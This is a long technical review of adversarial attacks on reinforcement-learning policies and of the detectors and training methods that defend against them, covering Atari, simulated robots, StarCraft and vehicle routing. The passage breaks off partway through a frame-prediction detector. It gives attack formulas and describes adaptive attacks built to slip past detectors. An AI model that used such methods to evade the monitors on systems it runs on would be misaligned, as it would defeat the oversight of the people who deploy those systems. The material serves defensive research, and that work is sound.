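# Supervised and unsupervised defences against adversarial attacks on neural-network policies, and why detection thresholds depend on the data

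## How a neural-network policy is attacked and what a detector decides

An adversarial attack on a neural-network policy is a change to what a trained decision-making network observes, computed to make the network act badly. The network may play a video game, drive a car or move a robot, and the change may be too small for a person to notice. Research on such attacks began with image classifiers. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny, carefully directed changes to a picture could make a network mislabel it. By 2017 several groups had shown that policies have the same weakness.

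A supervised defence trains the policy, or a separate detector, on examples generated from known attacks. An unsupervised defence models only how the system behaves without interference and treats departures from that behaviour as suspicious. Both kinds of detector decide by comparing a score with a threshold, and much of the practical difficulty lies in choosing that threshold.

### One agent and its observations

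A policy is a function from observations to actions. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write it as $\pi: X \to \Delta(A)$, meaning that it assigns a probability to every available action for each observation $x$. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to maximise the average total reward the agent collects over an episode.

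In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave an agent playing the Atari game Pong the last four screen images at every step. Each image was reduced to 84 by 84 grey values between 0 and 1, so one observation is a list of 28,224 numbers. The agent receives four images because a single image doesn't show which way the ball is moving. It outputs a probability for each of a few joystick moves.

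An attack on an image classifier changes the input to raise the network's loss on the true label. A game screen has no true label, so Huang and colleagues used the action the policy ranks highest, assuming that a well-trained policy usually ranks the right action highest. Policies trained as deep Q-networks (DQNs) needed an extra step. A DQN estimates the long-run value of each action and always takes the action with the highest value, so a tiny change to the input almost never changes the action, and the gradient the attacker needs is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the values into probabilities when computing the attack, but left the policy unchanged.

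The experiments covered four games and three training algorithms, with scores averaged over ten episodes. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. Saving the screen as an 8-bit image would erase such a change, because the 256 grey levels are about 0.004 apart. The result therefore applies to an attacker who can write directly to the network's input; one who alters the image before it is encoded needs a larger change. Access to the policy's weights mattered less, because perturbations computed on a different policy, even one trained with another algorithm, did less damage but still lowered the score significantly in most games.

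### Computing the perturbation

Let $a^*$ be the action that the policy prefers on the clean observation $x$, and let $J(x) = -\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x)$ be the loss for that action, which is small when the policy is confident in $a^*$ and grows as the confidence drops. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; J(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

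The effect of the attack budget $\epsilon$ depends on the norm. The $L_\infty$ norm caps the change to any single pixel but lets the attacker alter all of them. The $L_2$ norm caps the Euclidean length of $\delta$. The $L_1$ norm caps the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker can concentrate the whole change in a few pixels. On Pong, the $L_1$ attack of Huang and colleagues added a fake ball below the real one.

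Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a very cheap approximate solution in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big).$$

The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, and the attacker moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. If the loss were linear in the input, with weights $w$, this would be the optimal change and would raise the loss by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The sum has one term for each number in the observation, so with 28,224 numbers and an average weight of size 0.01, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.28. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) notes that even much larger noise misleads a classifier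 far less often.

Kurakin and colleagues also took the gradient step repeatedly:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k))\big\}.$$

$\alpha$ is a small step size, and the clipping function keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and inside the valid range. The attacker recomputes the gradient after each step, so the search can adjust to changes in the loss's slope and look for a stronger perturbation within the same budget. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets reduced it almost no further until $\epsilon$ passed 32 of the 255 grey levels. The iterated attack produced finer changes and fooled the classifier more often when $\epsilon$ was below 48. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common variant, starts from a random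 point inside the budget.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. They fix the outcome and look for the smallest change that produces it:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n,$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw output for option $i$, before conversion to probabilities, and $t$ is the option the attacker wants, which is an image class in the original experiments and an action when the attack is on a policy. The function $f$ falls to zero once the output for $t$ equals the highest output among the other options. If $\kappa$ is positive, $f$ keeps falling until the output for $t$ is higher by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets how much the attack's success counts relative to the size of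 the perturbation, and a binary search finds a small $c$ for which the attack still succeeds.

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, explain how these two settings affect an attack when a detector is present. If $c$ is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, a person or a detector can spot the change more easily. They find no rule the attacker could use to choose $\kappa$, because someone who does not know the detector cannot tell which level of confidence will pass as normal.

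All of these formulas concern a single observation. A game of Pong contains many observations, and many wrong moves don't reduce the reward because the paddle has time to recover while the ball is at the far end. A test of a policy therefore needs to measure both the share of actions that an attack changes and how much reward it removes.

### Attacks through another agent's behaviour

Observations are one of five targets that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) list in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, along with the environment, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, pointed out that an attacker usually cannot edit a victim's input directly but can often act in the victim's surroundings, as another driver does on a road. They trained opponents against fixed victims in simulated two-player robot games.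 In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The trained blocker never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions and won 86% of episodes, against 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a constant, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning almost entirely through what the runner observed rather than by physically obstructing it.

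An attack through an opponent's actions has no perturbation, and therefore no $\epsilon$, so a search for altered pixels or joint readings would find nothing. Gleave and colleagues did find a trace in the victim's network. They fitted a statistical model to the network's activations during play against a normal opponent, and the adversary induced activations that were unlikely under that model. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a detector for backdoors (behaviour that an attacker plants in a policy and triggers later), reports separate averages for triggers in the observation and triggers in an opponent's actions.

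### What the attacker knows about the detector

An attacker who computes a perturbation against the policy alone mounts a static attack. An adaptive attacker brings the defence into the computation. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to an image classifier and wrote down what an adaptive attacker would maximise:

$$(1-\sigma)\, J_{\text{cls}}(x') + \sigma\, J_{\text{det}}(x').$$

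$J_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss on the true label. $J_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's loss on the correct label, "attacked", so raising it makes the altered image pass for a clean one. The attacker weights the two losses with $\sigma$, which lies between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) adds an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows the type of detector but not its architecture or training data, and has to work from an estimate.

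Researchers disagree about how much knowledge to grant the attacker. Metzen and colleagues observe that a detector's output, unlike a classifier's, usually stays inside the system. Miller and colleagues think an attacker is less likely to have full knowledge of the detector than of the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) takes the stricter view that the attacker begins after the designer has completely specified the defence, and can use knowledge of it within the stated threat model. Experience favours the stricter view, since Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests. An adaptive attacker can also fall back on the static attack, so a detection rate measured on static attacks is at best an upper limit on the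 rate against adaptive ones.

### A score and a threshold

A detector computes a detection score $s(x)$ for an observation, or for a stretch of an episode, and raises an alarm when $s(x) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold that someone must choose. If low values are the suspicious ones, as with a probability of being normal, one flips the sign of the score. The detector network of Metzen and colleagues outputs a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability of an attack. MagNet, one of the detectors in the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues, passes an image through a network trained to reconstruct clean images and uses the reconstruction error as its score.

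Suppose an agent receives 10,000 observations, of which an attacker has altered 100, and the detector produces these counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The detector flags 90 of the 100 attacked observations, so its true positive rate, which many papers call recall, is 90%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean observations, a false positive rate of 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 out of 585, or about 15%. In a test with 5,000 attacked and 5,000 clean observations, the same detector with the same two rates would flag 4,500 and 250, and its precision would rise to about 95%. Precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to a deployment in which attacks are rare. Even a modest false positive rate can be unworkable. At 5%, an agent that takes ten decisions a second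 would set off a false alarm every two seconds on average.

Lowering $\tau$ catches more attacks but also flags more clean observations. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible $\tau$ gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked observation scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing scores because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold or on how common attacks are. However, two detectors with equal AUCs can differ widely at the low false positive rates that a running system requires.

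Aldahdooh and colleagues compute the true positive rate only over attacks that fooled the model. A tester who also counts perturbations that left the policy's action unchanged will get a different rate from the same detector.

### Where attack examples enter

Aldahdooh and colleagues call a detector supervised if its designer used attack examples to design or train it, and unsupervised if the designer used only clean data. *MEAD* (2022), a method for evaluating detectors, makes much the same distinction. This distinction is too coarse for a working system, because someone has to choose data separately for learning the score, setting the threshold, and deciding how to respond to an alarm.

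In this report, a defence is unsupervised if its score comes from clean operation or from the policy alone. MagNet is unsupervised because its reconstruction network learns only from clean images. Metzen and colleagues generated an attacked copy of every training image and trained their detector on the labelled pairs, so its score is supervised.

An engineer can set the threshold from clean runs or pick the value that best separates clean observations from attacked ones. The second method requires attack examples, even if the score did not.

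When a detector flags an attack, Metzen and colleagues suggest disabling autonomous operation and requesting human intervention, which requires no attack data. Retraining the policy does require such data. Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned a victim policy against the opponent that had beaten it. This protected the victim from that opponent, but rerunning the same attack found another that could beat it.

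One system can be unsupervised at one stage and supervised at the next. Aldahdooh and colleagues review two detectors that use kernel density, an estimate of how closely training examples crowd around an input. Feinman and colleagues estimate the density from training data, then train a classifier on features of clean, noisy and attacked images, including their densities. Pang and colleagues also estimate densities, but they flag any image whose density falls below a threshold and use no attack examples. The review classes Feinman's detector as supervised and Pang's as unsupervised.

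How much attack examples improve detection depends on the score the detector uses. *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) compares several scores for image classifiers, with and without supervision. Local intrinsic dimensionality, which uses the distances from an input to its neighbours, reached an AUC of 0.835 with supervision and 0.776 without. A score based on persistence diagrams, a topological summary, reached 0.884 with supervision and 0.873 without, and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. The supervised results are also less realistic, since a defender cannot know in advance which algorithm an attacker will use.

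## Defences built from known attacks

Supervised defences either detect attacks or harden the policy so that it keeps choosing good actions even when an attack goes undetected. The success of both depends on how closely attacks in deployment resemble those used in training.

### Detectors trained as classifiers

To train a detector as a classifier, the designer labels each clean input 0 and its attacked copy 1. Training then adjusts the detector's weights so that its output $p(x)$, a number between 0 and 1, minimises the cross-entropy loss over all $N$ examples,

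$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_i$ is the label of input $x_i$. An attacked input adds about 0.1 to the sum if the detector outputs 0.9, and about 2.3 if it outputs 0.1, so confident mistakes count most.

If attacks are rarer in use than in training, the detector's output overstates the probability of an attack. When the training set has one attacked copy per clean input, an output of 0.9 means the odds of an attack are 9 to 1. If an attacker alters only one observation in a hundred, the same output means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

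Metzen and colleagues trained a 32-layer image classifier on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then froze its weights and attached their detector to one of its inner layers, so the detector took the classifier's features as input rather than raw pixels. A middle layer worked best for detecting FGSM and its iterated version, but a deeper layer was better for DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest boundary between classes.

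Each detector was tested on the same attack that had supplied its training examples, using a test set that was half clean and half attacked. Detectors were right more than 80% of the time against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time against attacks that pushed it below 10%.

Performance on other attacks was uneven. A detector trained at a small $\epsilon$ worked reasonably well at larger ones, but one trained at a large $\epsilon$ often missed smaller changes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, describes the same weakness in a closely related detector. A likely reason is that a detector trained only on large changes never has to learn how clean inputs differ from slightly altered ones.

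The type of attack mattered too. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on FGSM detected FGSM with 89% accuracy, but an iterated attack under the $L_2$ norm with only 66%, where guessing gives 50%. Detectors trained on DeepFool reached at least 81% on every attack in that experiment, but on CIFAR10 they carried over poorly to other attacks. A designer therefore can't assume that training on one "strong" attack will cover the others on any data. Metzen and colleagues suggest that a detector carries over when different attacks are consistent in which of the many possible perturbations they produce.

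The original detector did little better than chance against an adaptive attacker who gave the detector's loss 30% or 40% of the weight, while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. To harden the detector, the researchers recomputed the attacks on every batch of training images against the current detector, drawing the attacker's weighting at random each time. With an $\epsilon$ of one grey level, the hardened detector stayed above 70% accuracy for every weighting, in a test that used the same attack procedure as the training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) confirmed that the detector caught 99% of simple attacks, but defeated it with an attack designed specifically against it.

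### Recognising a hostile opponent

For policies, a classifier can also use the order of events. In *Know Your Enemy*, Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion (2023) trained detectors to recognise the hostile opponents developed by Gleave and colleagues, which beat a victim through their movements alone. The victim is a simulated robot that tries to kick a ball past a goalkeeper. They recorded 4,500 episodes with hostile goalkeepers and 4,500 with normal ones. At each time step they saved the robot's observation (384 numbers) and the activations of 128 units in its network.

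Classifying single time steps worked poorly. The best of four standard classifiers, a random forest, scored 99.9% on its training data but only about 71% on test data, so it had largely memorised the examples. The 71% may also overstate how well it detected attacks, because hostile episodes lasted 296 steps on average and normal ones 184. If the researchers did not balance the time steps, answering "hostile" every time would have scored about 62%.

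A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward, reached about 98% accuracy when given whole episodes of either observations or activations. A hostile goalkeeper is much easier to recognise from a long run of postures than from a single one, which can resemble normal play.

A kicker needs the answer before the episode ends, so the researchers also ran the LSTM at every time step on the episode so far. They averaged its last 35 outputs, where 0 means hostile and 1 means normal. An average below 0.05 counted as hostile, an average above an upper threshold counted as normal, and anything in between left the question open. *A Classification Based Approach to Identifying and Mitigating Adversarial Behaviours* (2023), a longer paper by the same researchers, compares three upper thresholds on 250 episodes, using activations:

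| Upper threshold | Correct after 40% of the episode | Wrong after 40% | Correct at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 163 | 6 | 239 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 109 | 0 | 244 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 86 | 0 | 194 | 1 |

They set the upper threshold at 0.8, accepting later verdicts in exchange for fewer wrong ones. The reported live accuracy of 97.6% is exactly 244 out of 250, so they appear to have chosen the threshold on the same episodes used to measure accuracy, which makes the figure somewhat optimistic. For the detector that used observations, they raised the upper threshold to 0.975, although the game, the opponents and the network design were the same. On average, the detectors recognised a hostile goalkeeper about a third of the way through an episode.

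When the alarm went off, the kicker replaced the goalkeeper's observed position with its position at the start of the episode, the same masking that had protected victims in the work of Gleave and colleagues. The kicker's win rate, averaged over nine pairings of kicker and hostile goalkeeper, rose from 55.3% to 72.1% with the observation-based detector and to 72.5% with the activation-based one. The researchers report a gain of about 17%, which is in percentage points and amounts to roughly 30% more wins. False alarms make the kicker play worse, because it then ignores a normal goalkeeper. In live play, the observation-based detector never mistook a normal goalkeeper for a hostile one, while the activation-based detector misjudged 2.6% of them.

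The detector was tested against the same three hostile goalkeepers that had supplied its training examples. The results don't show how it would do against a new one, and an attacker can train new ones. When Caulfield Curley and colleagues added a goalkeeper that moved at random, the activation-based classifier separated both random and hostile behaviour from normal play well, but told the two apart with only 68% accuracy. It may have been responding mostly to unusual behaviour, which a detector could learn to notice without any attack examples. The researchers reply that random opponents are rare and that ignoring one does the kicker no harm.

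### Training detector and attacker against each other

Caulfield Curley and colleagues suggest that future work penalise the hostile agent during training whenever a classifier can recognise it. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026) applied a similar idea in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, training both the attacker and the detector as neural-network policies. The victims in their simulation are drivers who follow a navigation service, not neural-network policies.

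The attacker adds a false delay $a_e^t$ to the true travel time $w_e^t$ of road segment $e$ at time $t$, and drivers choose routes from the sum. People have done this to a real service by pulling a cart full of phones slowly along a street, which made the service report a traffic jam. The attacker tries to make the total travel time of all vehicles as long as possible. At each step the detector receives the reported travel times, together with a short history of earlier ones, and either raises an alarm or does nothing. A correct alarm ends the attack. The detector's training minimises

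$$\sum_{r} s_r T_r + C_f\,|F|,$$

where $s_r$ is the number of vehicles on trip $r$, $T_r$ is how long the trip takes, $|F|$ is the number of false alarms and $C_f$ is the cost of each one. The engineer does not set a threshold directly. Instead, $C_f$ determines how readily the detector raises an alarm, so someone has to decide how much extra driving one false alarm is worth. The attacker has no fixed budget $\epsilon$ either, because larger false delays are easier to detect.

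Training starts with an attacker that never attacks and a detector that never raises an alarm. In each round, the researchers train a new attacker against the current mix of detectors, then a new detector against the current mix of attackers. They add the new policies to the two pools and calculate a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing how often it uses each of its policies. The rounds continue until new policies no longer noticeably change the outcome.

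The tests used two artificial road networks, with 16 and 55 road segments, and a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 76. Measured by total travel time, the equilibrium detector beat the best alternative defence by 4% on the smallest network, 34% on the middle one and 14% on Sioux Falls. The alternatives included an unsupervised detector, which fitted a multivariate normal distribution to attack-free traffic and raised an alarm when recent travel times were too unlikely. The equilibrium detector also remained effective against two simpler attacks from earlier research that were not used in its training. The researchers report figures of 35%, 24% and 38% for its effect under the worst attack, but do not make clear whether these are the remaining delay or the reduction in delay.

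This design partly solves the problem of the unseen attacker, because the detector trains against opponents that have adapted to it. However, the Nash equilibrium guarantee requires each side to find its best possible reply in every round. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best replies, so a better-trained attacker might still evade the detector. Eghtesad and colleagues evaluate the defences by travel time rather than by true and false positive rates, so their results are hard to compare with those of other detectors.

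### Penalising changes of action within the budget

A hardened policy is meant to withstand attacks without a detector. Early methods attacked the agent during training so that it would learn to cope, but this often failed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, tried the approach on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, attacking half of the training steps. When tested without attacks, the resulting policy earned a reward of 174, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary one. An agent misled during training ends up in worse situations and has to learn from those, whereas an image classifier trained on attacked photographs still has the correct labels to learn from.

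Zhang and colleagues described the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). The world is in a true state $s$, and the adversary shows the agent a different state $\hat{s}$, chosen from a permitted set

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s}-s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

The agent chooses its action from $\hat{s}$, but the world responds from $s$. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ without an attack, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and let $\tilde{V}_\pi(s)$ be the same quantity under the worst possible adversary. Zhang and colleagues proved that

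$$\max_s \big\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big\} \;\le\; \alpha \,\max_s \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

$$\alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|.$$

$D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of actions. $\max|R|$ is the largest reward for a single step. If the permitted changes to the observation barely alter the action probabilities, an attack limited to those changes can't reduce the reward much.

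In practice the bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800, while the maximum return of any policy is 100. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the action probabilities change by less than about half a percentage point. It is still useful because it identifies a quantity to reduce in training.

For policies that choose continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, Zhang and colleagues worked with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy outputs a mean action $\mu_\theta(s)$, and the agent draws its action from a normal distribution around that mean with covariance $\Sigma$. The penalty, or regulariser, is

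$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_s \max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big).$$

For a DQN, which takes the action $a^*$ with the highest estimated value $Q$, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q_\theta(\hat s,a)-Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*)\big],\;-c\Big\}.$$

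This second penalty stops falling once $a^*$ leads every other action by at least $c$ for every permitted observation.

In each training update, the agent first collects states by acting in the simulator. For each state, the algorithm then searches $B(s)$ for the observation that changes the action most. Finally, it adds $\kappa\mathcal{R}(\theta)$ to the usual training loss and adjusts the weights, where $\kappa$ sets how much smoothness counts relative to reward. In the continuous case, a plain gradient search would never leave its starting point, because the gradient of the difference is zero at $\hat{s}=s$. Zhang and colleagues either added random noise to the search or replaced the network with a simplified version that gives an upper limit on the change.

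The upper limit also makes some guarantees possible. An attack with an $\epsilon$ of 1/255, one grey level, cut an ordinary DQN's score in Pong from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. The hardened DQN still scored 21, and the calculation proved that no attack within the budget could change any of its actions during the test games. In the game RoadRunner, the same guarantee covered only 47.5% of actions. The guarantees apply to actions, not reward. Zhang and colleagues consider it infeasible to guarantee reward for most tasks, because that would require tracing every consequence of a changed action.

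### Training against a learned adversary

A policy can be exploitable even when its network is not at fault. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* with an agent that moves across a small grid towards a target and must avoid traps. The agent's policy is a simple table rather than a neural network, yet an adversary that misreports the agent's position by one cell can still steer it into a trap repeatedly. Smoothing a network does not directly address this weakness.

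Their remedy relies on the fact that finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary's action is the perturbation, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The adversary needs no access to the policy's weights or gradients. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the strongest earlier attack reduced an ordinary policy's reward from 7,117 to 489. The learned adversary reduced it to −660 by making the robot run backwards.

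Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) uses such an adversary during training. With agent weights $\theta$ and adversary weights $\phi$, it aims to solve

$$\max_\theta\,\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

$$\Delta_t\sim\nu_\phi(\cdot\mid s_t),\qquad \hat s_t=\operatorname{Proj}_{B(s_t)}(s_t+\Delta_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat s_t).$$

The adversary $\nu_\phi$ proposes a change $\Delta_t$, the projection trims it to the budget, and the agent acts on the result. Training repeats four steps:

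1. Hold the adversary fixed, let the agent act under attack, and record the perturbed observations, actions and rewards.
2. Update the agent from this record.
3. Hold the agent fixed, run it again, and record the true states, the adversary's perturbations and the negated rewards.
4. Update the adversary from this second record.

The adversary changes along with the agent, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a single opponent. ATLA works better when the agent has a memory, because earlier observations and actions help it work out where it really is. In the grid example, a policy that used its history removed almost all of the adversary's effect. The researchers therefore gave the agent an LSTM for the robot tasks.

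The table shows average rewards without an attack and under the worst attack found. SA-PPO is PPO with the smoothness penalty, and the last column shows a method that combines ATLA, an LSTM and a similar penalty. For each method, the researchers trained 21 agents, attacked each with hundreds of adversaries and reported the results for the agent with median robustness.

| Robot (budget $\epsilon$) | PPO, clean / attacked | SA-PPO, clean / attacked | ATLA with LSTM, clean / attacked | ATLA with LSTM and penalty, clean / attacked |
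|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

ATLA with the penalty had the highest reward under attack on all four robots, although it barely beat ATLA alone on Walker2d. On Ant, which has 111 readings per observation compared with 11 or 17 for the others, ATLA without the penalty did much worse than SA-PPO. Both weaknesses seem to be real, and fixing one does not fix the other.

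ATLA also takes a lot of computation because it has to train two networks. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) points out that training the adversary can be the bottleneck. The paper's variant, PA-ATLA, trains the adversary more efficiently and generally produced more robust agents when computing time was limited.

### Lost reward on clean observations

A hardened policy often earns less reward when nobody is attacking. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO roughly halved this clean reward. But in the 2020 experiments, the same penalty raised the clean reward on Humanoid, a robot with 376 readings, from 5,271 to 6,624. Too heavy a penalty is clearly harmful, and the clean reward on Hopper fell to 1,436 with the largest $\kappa$ that the researchers tried.

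Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared policies trained for clean reward (the reward without an attack) with policies trained for reward under the strongest adversary. Training against the adversary lowered the clean reward by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 68% on Ant and 72% on HalfCheetah, but it raised the worst reward under attack on Ant from −3,107 to 1,648.

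Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If average reward is all that matters, these figures imply that the hardened Ant policy is better only when an attacker disrupts more than about 44% of episodes. For HalfCheetah, the break-even point is about 74%. For the combined ATLA agents in the table, it is at most 23%, and on Hopper they lose no clean reward. Average reward is the wrong measure if one failure can kill someone, but the comparison shows that the amount of clean reward given up for robustness varies greatly with the training method.

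Researchers have disagreed about whether robustness always requires giving up reward. It does in an example that Zhang and colleagues gave in 2020, which has three states and two actions. The best ordinary policy earns 100, but an adversary that can make any state look like any other reduces this to 0. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random earns 50 with or without the adversary.

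Li and colleagues consider a narrower case, where the adversary can show the agent only states that have the same best action as the true state. They report that the best ordinary policy is then also the best robust one. The two results are compatible because the three-state example violates this condition. Whether the condition holds depends on whether $\epsilon$ is large enough to make one state look like another that calls for a different action.

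If the two goals agree in principle, something else must explain the losses on the robots, and Li and colleagues attribute them to the training process. Gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and stop where no small step helps. Training against the strongest adversary creates many such stopping points, where the policy is robust but earns little reward. Their method, BARPO, adjusts the adversary's strength during training so that the policy can move past these points. It consistently earned more reward than plain worst-case training, both with and without attacks. They say BARPO narrows the gap between theory and practice but does not close it.

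A defence could also keep several policies and switch between them. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2018 design by Havens and colleagues, in which a master agent detects the adversary and chooses among sub-policies. This would avoid much of the performance lost when there is no attack, but it again requires a reliable detector.

### Attacks outside the training budget

The smoothness penalty and ATLA both need a value of $\epsilon$ before training begins, and neither constrains the policy outside $B(s)$. A penalty computed for a large $\epsilon$ also covers every smaller one, because the smaller set lies inside the larger. A designer hardening a policy might therefore want to choose a large $\epsilon$, but a larger set is also more likely to contain situations that require different actions. The detectors of Metzen and colleagues, by contrast, generalised better from small changes to large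 ones than from large to small.

The shape of the set of allowed changes matters as well as its size. The guarantee for Pong covers any change of up to one grey level per pixel, so it does not cover the fake ball that Huang and colleagues drew with an $L_1$ attack, which alters a few pixels by much more.

Some attacks leave the victim's observations accurate, so there is no perturbation for a defence to limit. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that take no part in the victim's task but share its surroundings, such as neutral soldiers in the strategy game StarCraft II or other cars on a road. Neutral soldiers cut the victims' win rate from 100% to 4% on one StarCraft map and from 96% to 0% on another. In a simulated highway task, the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12%.

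On one StarCraft map, simple retraining against the bystanders raised the victims' win rate under attack from zero to 80%, but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. This suggests that the victims had adapted to those particular bystanders and partly forgotten the ordinary task. Their training also failed to settle on a stable policy.

A more elaborate defence, PATROL, treats attack and defence as a game between two players. On a map with one victim and one attacker, the victim won 82% of games under attack and 98% without an attack. With CAMP, a defence designed for altered observations, the victim won only 6% of attacked games on the same map. When the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them, the win rate with PATROL under attack fell to 38%.

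Peng and colleagues conclude that no existing method can defend against or detect their attack. They tested retraining, PATROL and CAMP, but no detector that classifies the behaviour of other agents, so their evidence about detection is weak. Caulfield Curley and colleagues had trained such a detector on accurate observations of a hostile goalkeeper. A similar detector might recognise hostile bystanders, but it would first need labelled episodes of them.

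## Detectors that learn the normal course of an episode

An engineer who has no recordings of attacks can still train a detector on attack-free episodes, which are easy to record. Observations in a normal episode follow regular patterns. For example, the ball in Pong moves in a straight line between bounces, and a walking robot's knee bends and straightens in a steady rhythm. An attacker who alters observations tends to break these patterns, and a detector can look for the break in the observations, the sequence of actions, or the activations inside the policy network.

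### Comparing the real frame with a predicted one

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, built a detector for Atari agents around a second network that predicts game frames. It goes through four steps at each time $t$:

1. The prediction network $G$ takes the last $m$ frames and the last $m$ actions and computes what the current frame should look like, $\hat x_t = G(x_{t-m},\dots,x_{t-1},\,a_{t-m},\dots,a_{t-1})$.
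2. The policy computes its action probabilities for the predicted frame $\hat x_t$ and again for the real frame $x_t$.
3. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which gives the score
$$s_t=\sum_a \big|\pi(a\mid\hat x_t)-\pi(a\mid x_t)\big| .$$
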